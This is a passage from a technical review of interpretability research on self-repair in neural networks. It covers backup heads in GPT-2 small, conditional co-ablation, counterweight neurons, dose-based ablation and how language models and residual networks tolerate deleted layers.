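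On average, the repair was only partial, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit somewhat. The amount of repair for the same head varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, and the model predicted the token better without the head. For some heads in a smaller Pythia model, the direct effect on the correct token's logit had no clear relation to how much that logit fell when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules such as "70% of the direct effect comes back".

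Self-repair is common but unreliable for any particular input. It reduces the average damage across many tokens, but on some tokens the damage is as large as it would be without self-repair, or larger.

### Searching for dormant backups

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they happened to ablate all the name movers at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches for backup heads systematically. The method starts with a set of heads *S* already identified, such as the name movers, and looks for other heads that become more important once *S* is removed.

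For each candidate head *u*, they compare two ablations. Let *z* be the model's logits with nothing removed, and let a subscript list what has been removed. Then

effect of *u* in the intact model: *z* − *z*ᵤ

effect of *u* after *S* is gone: *z*ₛ − *z*ₛ₊ᵤ

score of *u* = size of the second effect − size of the first.

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token. This measure ignores equal shifts in all logits, which don't change the probabilities. A head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.09 when *S* is removed scores 0.08, while a head whose effect stays at 0.50 scores zero, however important it is.

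The comparison is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let *q* be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not. Let *b* be the activity of a backup, which is 1 until someone ablates it, and let the signal for the right answer be

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

A third component, *n*, is also active but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model *q* = 1, so the signal is 1 whatever *b* is, and ablating either *b* or *n* changes nothing. Gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change in a component, do not distinguish *b* from *n* either, because the gradient for *b* is 1 − *q* = 0 and the gradient for *n* is also 0. Once the primary heads are removed, *q* = 0 and the signal equals *b*, so ablating *b* removes the signal, while ablating *n* still has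 no effect.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, taking the three name movers as *S* and ranking the other 141 heads. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. Their score reached an AUC of 0.941 for the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. The best standard importance score that uses only the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave 0.758, because it also ranks heads highly if they were already important before the removal.

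The eight heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any damage of similar severity. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. With these sets as *S* instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged only 0.40.

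Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight listed backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, though a random ranking would put fewer than one there on average. The test also favours the method somewhat, since Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list from the intact model alone. It contained five heads that attend to and copy the right name but contribute little. On this list, the method had an AUC of 0.983 and single ablation had 0.444.

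Real backups are also partly active before any ablation, when the eight together already added 0.57 to the margin. Ranking heads by how closely their activity correlated with that of the name movers identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93, without removing any heads. The proof covers only scores computed for each head separately, so comparing heads can reveal a backup in the intact model.

### How much the backups contribute

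Gong and colleagues also added up the direct contributions of different heads to the margin, before and after they removed the name movers.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 listed backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The name movers had contributed 2.52 to the right answer's margin, but removing them reduced it by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads made up about 1.1 of the difference, and the other 133 heads made up about 1.2. As a group, those 133 heads had lowered the margin before the removal but raised it afterwards. The backup heads therefore explain at most half of why the loss was so small.

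Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response mattered. After removing the name movers, they held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model so that the backups could not compensate. The margin fell by another 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups protect the answer, but about two thirds of the original margin remained.

The loss of 0.28 is 11% of the margin, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same three heads. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 sentence templates, with an average margin of 3.56, so their 5% is a loss of about 0.18. Gong and colleagues used one template, with a margin of 2.57, and zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of a head's output. Either the templates or the type of ablation could explain the gap, so the two figures do not conflict. The type of ablation has less effect on the search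 for backups, which had an AUC of 0.974 when Gong and colleagues used mean ablation.

The evidence from other behaviours and models is weaker, because no other behaviour has a list of known backup heads. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests in which they removed one of four groups of heads, then held each remaining head at its original output to measure how much repair it had provided. Their score ranked heads in a similar order to this measurement in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

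They also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a random sequence of tokens that had started to repeat. They removed the four main induction heads, which continue the sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier, along with ten more heads that their score picked out. In every model, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the four induction heads and ten random heads. But removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model did about as much damage on average (6.9 times as much as random heads, compared with 6.7 for their score). Many of the heads their score picked out may therefore have been important before the induction heads were removed. These tests show that the method finds important heads, but fall far short of showing that large models contain many dormant backups.

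### Joint damage and the sum of single damages

Ablating two parts separately and then together tests whether one compensates for the loss of the other. Suppose parts A and B each send a signal of 1, and ablating a part sets its signal to 0. The intact network outputs 1, and damage is the drop in that output.

| Arrangement | Output | Lose A | Lose B | Sum of the two | Lose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
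| Either part is enough | larger of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The parts share the work | (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts are necessary | A × B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither part matters | always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two parallel pathways can replace each other, removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added together, because after either single removal the other pathway still produces the output. If the parts form a chain and the output needs both, removing both does less damage than that sum, because removing one already destroys the output and removing the other adds no further damage. If parallel pathways merely add their contributions, the damage from removing both equals the sum.

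The name movers and their backups clearly follow the first pattern. Gong and colleagues report these losses from the margin of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 while the name movers are present and by 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) once they are gone, more than three times as much. For random sets of heads of the same size, removing both sets together lowered the margin by about the sum of their separate effects. With all eleven heads removed, about half the margin remained, and the model still ranked the right name higher on 71% of the prompts.

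Within each group, the loss from removing all the heads together is slightly below the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. A researcher who tested only the three name movers would have found no sign of redundancy, because the heads that compensate for them were outside the group. A joint loss close to the sum therefore rules out compensation among the removed parts, but not compensation by other parts of the network.

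The result also depends on how damage is measured. Suppose two heads each contribute 3 to a margin of 6, and nothing compensates when either is removed. Removing both lowers the margin by 6, exactly the sum of the single losses. But the right name's share of the probability falls from 99.8% to 95.3% when one head is removed and to 50% when both are. The joint loss of about 50 percentage points is more than five times the sum of the single losses, which is about 9 points. Measuring damage in probability can therefore make two heads whose effects add look like each other's backups. Gong and colleagues avoided this by using the margin.

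Some researchers also use "redundancy" to describe cases where removing two parts together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* is one example. The features ablated in that paper may well overlap in what they represent, but this pattern isn't evidence that one feature covers for the loss of another. It also occurs in a chain with no spare parts, where the damage from removing each part overlaps even though the parts do different jobs.

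Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer with 16 attention heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, by whether they came from a top quark. They describe a chain of six heads in which an early head supplies most of the signal, heads in the next layer relay it and a late head reads it out. Ablating the main source alone cut the margin for top-quark jets by 1.49, and ablating one of the relays alone cut it by 1.47. If that relay only passed on the source's signal, ablating both would cut the margin by about 1.5, half of the 2.96 obtained by adding the two separate effects. That overlap would not make the heads redundant, because losing either one would already do the full damage.

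Rai and Ganguly do say that the network has learned a "somewhat redundant representation", but for a different reason. They kept six heads at random, ablated the other ten and measured how well the network still separated the two kinds of jet. Over 200 trials the AUC averaged 0.869, compared with 0.979 for the whole network. Some sets of six scored above 0.93 and others below 0.65. Many small sets of heads evidently carry enough information for the task, so the network is redundant in the sense that information is spread across its parts. This redundancy gives fair protection on average but little in the worst case, because losing certain sets of ten heads badly degrades the classification.

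### When a removal changes nothing

The first and last rows of the two-part table differ only when both parts are removed. An ablation that does no damage therefore cannot by itself show whether the removed part is redundant or irrelevant.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether certain attention heads help Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity, predict which genes will respond when researchers suppress another gene. He ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links between genes, then removed the top ones. The AUC was 0.704 with every head in place, 0.703 without the top 20 and 0.701 without the top 50, and neither drop was statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically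 significant drop.

Kendiukhov presents this result under the heading of distributed redundancy, but later in the same paper he concludes that the regulatory heads make no causal contribution to the prediction. If the heads are redundant, removing them along with their counterparts should do serious damage, whereas if they are irrelevant, it should do no more damage than removing the counterparts alone.

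Kendiukhov's other results fit the idea that the heads are irrelevant to the prediction at least as well as they fit redundancy. The variance of a gene's activity, which can be calculated without a neural network, predicted which genes responded with an AUC of 0.881, and adding the model's attention to such simple measures did not improve predictions. He did check that the ablations altered the network's internal activity, and ablating the regulatory heads changed its output far more than ablating random ones, so the intervention did not fail. But a head can have a large effect on the output without affecting the prediction under test.

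Some of the null results may also have a simpler explanation. The baseline AUC of 0.704 is the same as the one Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If he scored the ablations on that layer too, removing anything after it could not have changed the result, because information only flows forwards through the network. This would explain why the AUC stayed at exactly 0.704 when he removed all the heads in layer 14 or the ordinary units in layer 15. In that case, these results would not be evidence of redundancy or robustness.

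The case for redundancy is much stronger in GPT-2 small because it rests on more than a null result. The name movers contributed 2.52 to the margin before they were removed. Other heads measurably changed afterwards, and preventing some of those heads from changing made the margin fall further. A claim that a harmless ablation reveals redundancy needs this kind of evidence.

Testing combinations of heads by trial and error takes many tests, because Geneformer's 324 heads form about 52,000 pairs and 5.6 million sets of three. Conditional co-ablation needs far fewer, because it fixes the removed set and tries the remaining heads one at a time. This would take 549 tests if the removed set were the 50 regulatory heads. But the method can miss backups that have backups of their own. If two heads can each replace the removed set, ablating either one still leaves the other, so both score zero and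 look irrelevant.

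## Is self-repair the work of backup parts?

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the eight known backup heads provided only about half of the compensation. The rest came from heads that, as a group, had been lowering the right name's margin. A head that stops lowering the margin helps the right answer as much as one that starts raising it by the same amount, but it doesn't have to duplicate anything. Whether self-repair is evidence of redundancy therefore depends on which of these changes produced it.

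### Training with dropout

If Wang and colleagues are right that dropout causes self-repair, training with dropout favors backup parts, because a network that relies heavily on one unit performs badly whenever dropout switches that unit off. Without dropout, every part is present at every training step, so a backup never lowers the training loss by replacing a missing part.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout or either of two related methods that randomly skip whole layers, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it might strengthen it. In a model that never lost a part during training, self-repair is more likely to be a by-product of something useful in the intact network. Rushing and Nanda also consider this possible. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds when they found that some of it was a side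 effect of simple arithmetic.

### Rescaling before the output

The arithmetic is in the final normalisation step. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head changes *S* to some other value *S*′. If no later head or unit responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

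Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head shortens the stream so that *S*/*S*′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling repairs 38% of the loss. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07, and removing the head would appear to help the model.

The stream usually does get shorter. A head that strongly supports the correct token tends to write in the same direction as other components, so subtracting its output shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. *S* fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They also tested a head in the model's last layer, where rescaling is the only possible source of self-repair. Zero ablation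 sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

On average across many layers, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this a rough indication, partly because they had to limit the figure for each token to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they say that rescaling explains at most 30% of self-repair, which is a different fraction. If a head contributes 0.5 and self-repair restores 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, but 30% of the self-repair is 0.09.

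Rescaling also protects the answer less than these figures suggest. Apart from any fixed offsets, it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can widen the gap between two tokens' logits but cannot change which ranks higher.

### Parts that stop opposing the answer

A second by-product comes from components that oppose each other. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one, reacting to it, adds −0.7*x*. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's −0.7*x*, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, which was the early component's net contribution all along. By the usual measure, 70% of the early component's direct effect has been repaired, even though no other component has taken over its function.

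Researchers call this opposition "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure". McGrath and colleagues found signs of anti-erasure in the feedforward layers in their experiment, and Rushing and Nanda looked for it in individual neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last feedforward layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron in that layer that compensated most for the ablation. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole was usually raising it.

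A few neurons often have a large effect on self-repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary with the text. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their effects mostly cancelled out, so a few erasing neurons are only part of the explanation.

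Attention heads can behave in the same way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts how McDougall and colleagues found that one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, which they call copy suppression. When the name movers are active, the model is already predicting "Mary" by the time the residual stream reaches this head, so the head suppresses "Mary". Removing the name movers weakens this prediction, so the head suppresses it less.

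Half of the compensation did not come from the backup heads, and copy suppression could account for much of that half. The combined contribution of the 133 other heads, which include both negative name movers, went from −0.77 to +0.39. This total could turn positive without any head starting to support the correct answer. For example, if the helpful heads in the group contributed 0.6 throughout, the opposing heads would only have to weaken from −1.37 to −0.21.

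### Layers that refine a guess

Rushing and Nanda also discuss an explanation that does involve alternative pathways, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer starts from the current estimate in the residual stream and corrects part of the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job. The first head to detect a signal that the job needs doing does it, and probably also writes a signal that the job is done. Ablating this head leaves the original signal in place, and a later head responds to it.

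Some of their experiments fit the hypothesis well. In GPT-2 Medium, they tripled a head's output and added it to the stream that the same head reads. The head's direct effect then fell, as the hypothesis predicts if the output includes a signal that the job is done. In the name-completion task, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began copying names. On ordinary text, backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. The backup heads can therefore do the job, but other heads have usually already done it.

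The hypothesis doesn't cover every head, since some became stronger when they received their own output. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. They suggest that such basic functions may have dedicated heads.

If the hypothesis is right about name copying, the name movers and their backups all respond to the same signal, so corrupting that signal would affect all of them at once despite their redundancy.

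### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair is released opposition, in which later components stop opposing a part's signal when the part is removed. One reason this has been hard to recognise, they suggest, is that an ablation only compares the network with the part present and with it removed. That comparison cannot show whether a later component switched on when the part disappeared or had been responding to it in proportion all along. They therefore vary the strength of the part's signal in steps.

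Ahmad and colleagues asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The margin was the average logit of words such as "true" minus the average logit of words such as "false", or the reverse when the statement was false. They used only pairs that the model judged correctly, about 500 to 600 per model.

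In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activity on each statement with its activity on the partner statement cut the average margin by 53% to 57%.

The dose *λ* measures how much of the core's normal signal is present. Let *a* be a core neuron's activity on the statement, *a*′ its activity on the partner, *m* the midpoint between them, and Δ = *a*′ − *a*. If an experimenter sets the neuron to a value *v*, the dose is

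*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

For example, suppose the neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so *m* = 4 and Δ = −4.

| Experimenter's choice | Value *v* | Dose *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the neuron alone | 6 | +1 |
| Use an average of 5 from some reference set | 5 | +0.5 |
| Use the midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Use the value from the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Set the neuron to zero | 0 | −2 |

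Only setting the neuron to the midpoint removes its evidence about whether the statement is true. Zero ablation reverses and doubles this evidence, while on the false partner it gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the correct evidence. Mean ablation gives an average dose near zero over a balanced set of statements, but individual pairs in the experiments received doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Resample ablation from a balanced set randomly gives a dose near +1 or −1. Different ablation methods therefore cause different disturbances, which may explain some of the variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda observed.

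The next step is to measure how much some later part contributes at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues hold the core at a dose and replace the later part's activity with its value on the partner statement, where they hold the core at the mirror-image value. The contribution *E* is the margin lost through this replacement. A positive *E* means that the part supports the right verdict, and a negative *E* means that it opposes it. Between *λ* = +1 and *λ* = −1, they find that approximately

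*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*.

The first term, "own", is what the part contributes at zero dose, when the core carries no evidence either way. The slope *γ* is the effect of the core's signal on the part's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and a part with a negative slope a counterweight.

One neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model has own = −0.393 and *γ* = −0.398. The formula gives

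- *E*(+1) = −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791 in the intact model
- *E*(0) = −0.393 with the core neutral
- *E*(−1) = −0.393 + 0.398 = +0.005 with the core reversed.

This neuron's measured contribution to the margin was about −0.76 with the core intact and about +0.04 with the core reversed. In the intact model, the neuron pushes against the right verdict, and about half of that push is a response to the core. Neutralising the core removes that half, which returns about 0.4 to the margin. Reversing the core removes the rest, because the neuron then pushes against a signal for the wrong verdict.

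### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts that receive the core's signal, chosen because their weights raise or lower words connected with truth or falsity. Most were single neurons, and the rest were components of attention heads or feedforward layers. Sixty-eight had a slope that differed reliably from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio reflects how the parts were chosen, so it is weak evidence about the whole network.

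The figure of 68 counts the parts that respond to the core, whether or not the response is straight. In a separate test of the response's shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured new values at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% of the variance (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama). However, joining the nearest measured points predicted the new values with about a quarter of the squared error, and a curve did better still. The response is therefore smooth and roughly, but not exactly, straight.

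Outside the range from +1 to −1, the line fails for most parts. For the Mistral neuron, it predicts a contribution of 2.39 at a dose of −7, but the measured value was about 1.6. The effects also differ greatly in size between models. Llama's steepest slope was only −0.032, against an average margin of about 3.9. In Gemma, reversing the core reduced the margin on true statements from about 4.4 to 1.55, and one neuron's contribution went from −1.42 to +0.47.

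A smooth average is good evidence against a component that switches on at the same dose for every statement, but weaker evidence against switching in general. If a neuron switched on at a different dose for each of 500 statements, its average response would also rise gradually.

Two other results suggest that the response comes from the trained network rather than the experiment. The four models respond in the same way before instruction training. The size of a part's slope can also be partly predicted from the weights, by measuring how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions the part reads (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). But a backup would also have to read the core's output, or something derived from it, to respond to its loss, so the correlation shows that the connection already exists but not whether it serves a counterweight or a backup.

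Rescaling plays almost no part in these results. Ahmad and colleagues checked one strong counterweight in each of three models, and rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while reversing a signal need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't cover deletions.

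The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, with the answer read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also tried the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core, and changed the dose by swapping the two names. Of the ten later heads that the swap could affect, seven fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89. The next steepest was a backup head's, at −0.13, and the slopes of all seven heads classed as backups add up to only −0.32.

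Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The contribution of the third, the second negative name mover, fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that this head was reacting to the copy-suppression head rather than directly to the core. When they controlled the copy-suppression head together with the core, its curve became nearly straight.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

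In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) present evidence that components often oppose each other in ordinary processing, which would make counterweights less surprising. They compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text, without ablating anything. For each pair of layers, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the two contributions, which is positive if the layers push the same way and negative if they push in opposite ways.

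In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. This is far from chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. If both contributions have the same length, the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added. Contributions from layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

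The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones.

If removing a layer also removes the next layer's correction, some self-repair follows automatically. The amount of self-repair is hard to predict from the cosine alone, because a layer's contribution has thousands of dimensions and only some of them affect the answer. Patrawala and colleagues find that the next layer cancels certain directions almost completely and reinforces a smaller set of others.

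They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. They tentatively link its absence to dropout, which GPT-2 uses and which Phi-3 adds to a design based on Llama 2. Only two families lack the pattern, so other differences could be responsible. If dropout does discourage this form of opposition, it would reduce one source of self-repair even if it also encouraged backups.

GPT-2 small nevertheless shows strong self-repair when its name movers are removed, and it has the copy-suppression head. Self-repair therefore does not require correction between neighbouring layers, and an average over whole layers can miss strong opposition from a single head.

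### Counterweight or backup?

The two accounts differ on what the compensating component does before an ablation. If it is a dormant backup, it contributes nothing to the answer until the primary heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it already responds to the core in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases this response. They describe the reported backup in GPT-2 small as the release of a connection that was active from the start.

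A straight line cannot distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup, because the simplest dormant backup also produces one. In Gong and colleagues' example, the backup's contribution is 1 − *q* when its activity is 1, where *q* is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are not. If *q* can also take values in between, this is the dose law with own = 1 and *γ* = −1. The backup would count as a counterweight because the slope is negative, but it never opposes the right answer. Its contribution just falls from the whole signal at zero dose to nothing at full dose.

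What distinguishes the two is the value of "own". The fitted lines for four parts of the Mistral model show how different the cases can be:

| Part of Mistral | own | *γ* | *E* in the intact model | *E* with the core neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in layer 31 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 |
| Neuron in layer 24 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 |
| Part of a head in layer 22 | +0.302 | −0.083 | +0.219 | +0.302 |
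| Another neuron in layer 24 | +0.070 | +0.042 | +0.112 | +0.070 |

The first three all meet Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight, but only the first opposes the right verdict. The second behaves like a dormant backup, contributing almost nothing in the intact model but supporting the right verdict once the core is neutral. The third supports the right verdict throughout, and more strongly without the core's signal, although its line fits less well. The last is a relay.

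Seven of the 34 counterweights across Gemma, Qwen and Mistral have fitted lines like those in the second or third row, with a contribution of zero or more in the intact model. Most of the seven are small, so released opposition explains most of the strong effects in this task, but the seven are still candidates for redundancy. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

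In GPT-2 small, the evidence suggests that the eight listed backup heads, as a group, carry the right name to the output by another route, and do so more strongly when the name movers are absent. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing these backups lowered the margin even with the name movers in place, and lowered it more once the name movers were gone. If the backups had mainly opposed the right name, removing them from the intact model would have raised the margin. The negative slopes that Ahmad and colleagues report for backup heads are also consistent with this account. The copy-suppression head is different because it normally pushes the right name down.

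An experiment could separate the cases head by head. The experimenter would replace a candidate head's output with its output for the other name, first in the intact model and then with the name movers held at zero dose. The expected changes in the margin are:

| Type of head | Replacement in the intact model | Replacement with the name movers neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Pure counterweight | Margin rises | Little change |
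| Dormant backup | Little change | Margin falls |
| Partly active backup | Margin falls | Margin falls further |
| Relay | Margin falls | Margin falls less |

A pure counterweight here has an "own" value close to zero. To find out whether a dormant backup switches on suddenly or gradually, the experimenter would also need to test many intermediate doses on single prompts, because averaging over prompts could hide a threshold.

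### Stability without a spare

To compare how each mechanism affects the output, suppose the core adds 3 to the margin and a second source with separate evidence adds 2. A counterweight subtracts half of the core's signal, whether that signal is positive or negative. A dormant backup adds 3 only when the core's signal is zero.

| Network | Core normal (+3) | Core silent (0) | Core reversed (−3) |
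|---|---|---|---|
| Core and second source | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| With a counterweight | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| With a dormant backup | 5 | 5 | −1 |

Silencing the core lowers the margin by 3 in the first network but by only 1.5 in the second, which has the counterweight. The second network's output is more stable, although no part has taken over the core's function. But the remaining margin is 2 in both networks. The loss is smaller in the second only because the counterweight had already lowered the margin before the core was silenced.

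The counterweight does protect the answer when the core's signal is wrong instead of missing. If the core's signal is reversed, the counterweight halves it, so the second source is still strong enough to keep the answer right. The dormant backup fully replaces a missing signal but does nothing about a wrong one, because it stays off while the core is active. An altered input is more likely to make the core's signal wrong than to remove it, so even a backup that works perfectly in ablation experiments may give no protection against an adversarial example.

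## How much of a network can be removed before its output fails?

The experiments described so far removed attention heads or neurons that researchers had already linked to one behaviour. Other experiments removed much larger or much smaller parts, and removing a larger part did not necessarily do more damage. An 8-billion-parameter language model can still predict text fairly well after losing a middle layer of around 200 million weights, while some models produce nonsense after losing a single weight.

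If deleting part of a network causes little measured damage, the network may be redundant. But the deleted part may also have contributed little, or the measure may be too coarse to detect the loss.

### Networks that can skip a layer

In older image classifiers such as VGG, each layer reads only the output of the layer before it. A residual network adds a skip connection around each block of layers, so that the signal leaving block *i* is the signal that entered it plus whatever the block computes:

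*y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ₋₁ + *f*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₋₁).

Deleting the block removes *f*ᵢ and lets *y*ᵢ₋₁ pass through unchanged. A transformer's residual stream works in the same way.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed treating a residual network as a collection of paths. Each path either goes through or skips each block, so three blocks give eight paths and *n* blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting one block breaks only the half of the paths that go through it. VGG has a single path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

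Veit and colleagues tested the effect of deleting parts of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using a 15-layer VGG and a 110-layer residual network made of 54 blocks. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that shrink the image, even though the network had never run with a block missing during training. Its error rate rose smoothly as the researchers deleted more blocks at random, reaching about 20% with ten blocks gone, and also rose smoothly when they shuffled the order of the blocks. They compare this to an ensemble, whose accuracy declines gradually as it loses members.

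Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand, but the number of paths left is a poor guide to the damage. Suppose each block multiplies its input by *a* and adds the result to the stream, so the signal grows by a factor of 1 + *a* at every block. Deleting one block removes half the paths and divides the output by 1 + *a*, which reduces it by about 5% if *a* = 0.05 and by 90% if *a* = 9. The network with *a* = 0.05 tolerates the deletion because the paths through the missing block contributed little to the output.

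Each of the 54 blocks also lies on half of all the paths, so the paths cannot fail independently, although the usual argument for redundancy depends on their doing so. The paths are not strictly separate channels either. The second block computes *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)), and because *f*₂ is nonlinear, this does not split into one contribution from *y*₀ and another from *f*₁(*y*₀).

The contrast with VGG shows that skip connections matter, but they can help even if no pathways are duplicated. Deleting a layer from a residual network only removes one contribution from the next layer's usual input, whereas deleting one from VGG gives the next layer a kind of input it has never received.

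### Deleting layers from language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one whole layer at a time, including its attention heads and feedforward units, or swapped two adjacent layers, then ran the models on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy without retraining.

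The accuracy plots show how often the altered model and the original ranked the same token first. This measure doesn't detect when the top token's lead over the others shrinks but it still ranks first. It can also overstate how stable longer outputs would be. If 5% of predictions change, and the changes are independent, a passage of 50 tokens comes out exactly the same only about 8% of the time. The new passage may be just as good, but whether the output counts as stable depends on whether "output" means one token or a whole text.

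The first layer is an exception and must fall outside the range of 72% to 95%. If it is deleted or swapped, the model spreads its probability over many tokens and predicts almost nothing. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, so every later layer depends on it. They note that earlier ablation studies also found the first layers important. Swapping the last two layers is similarly destructive in Pythia but does little damage in GPT-2.

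Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one. A swap keeps both layers' contributions, so the extra harm from deletion suggests that the remaining layers do not fully replace the missing one.

Deeper models tolerated layer deletions better, but each deletion also removed a smaller share of the model, one of 12 layers in GPT-2 small and one of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 tolerates deletions better than Pythia because its layers contain fewer parameters, and they suspect that dropout also made it more redundant. More generally, they suggest that skip connections let training build an ensemble of shallow sub-networks, and they cite self-repair as support. Self-repair supports this idea less than it appears to, because part of it comes from rescaling and from components that stop suppressing the answer.

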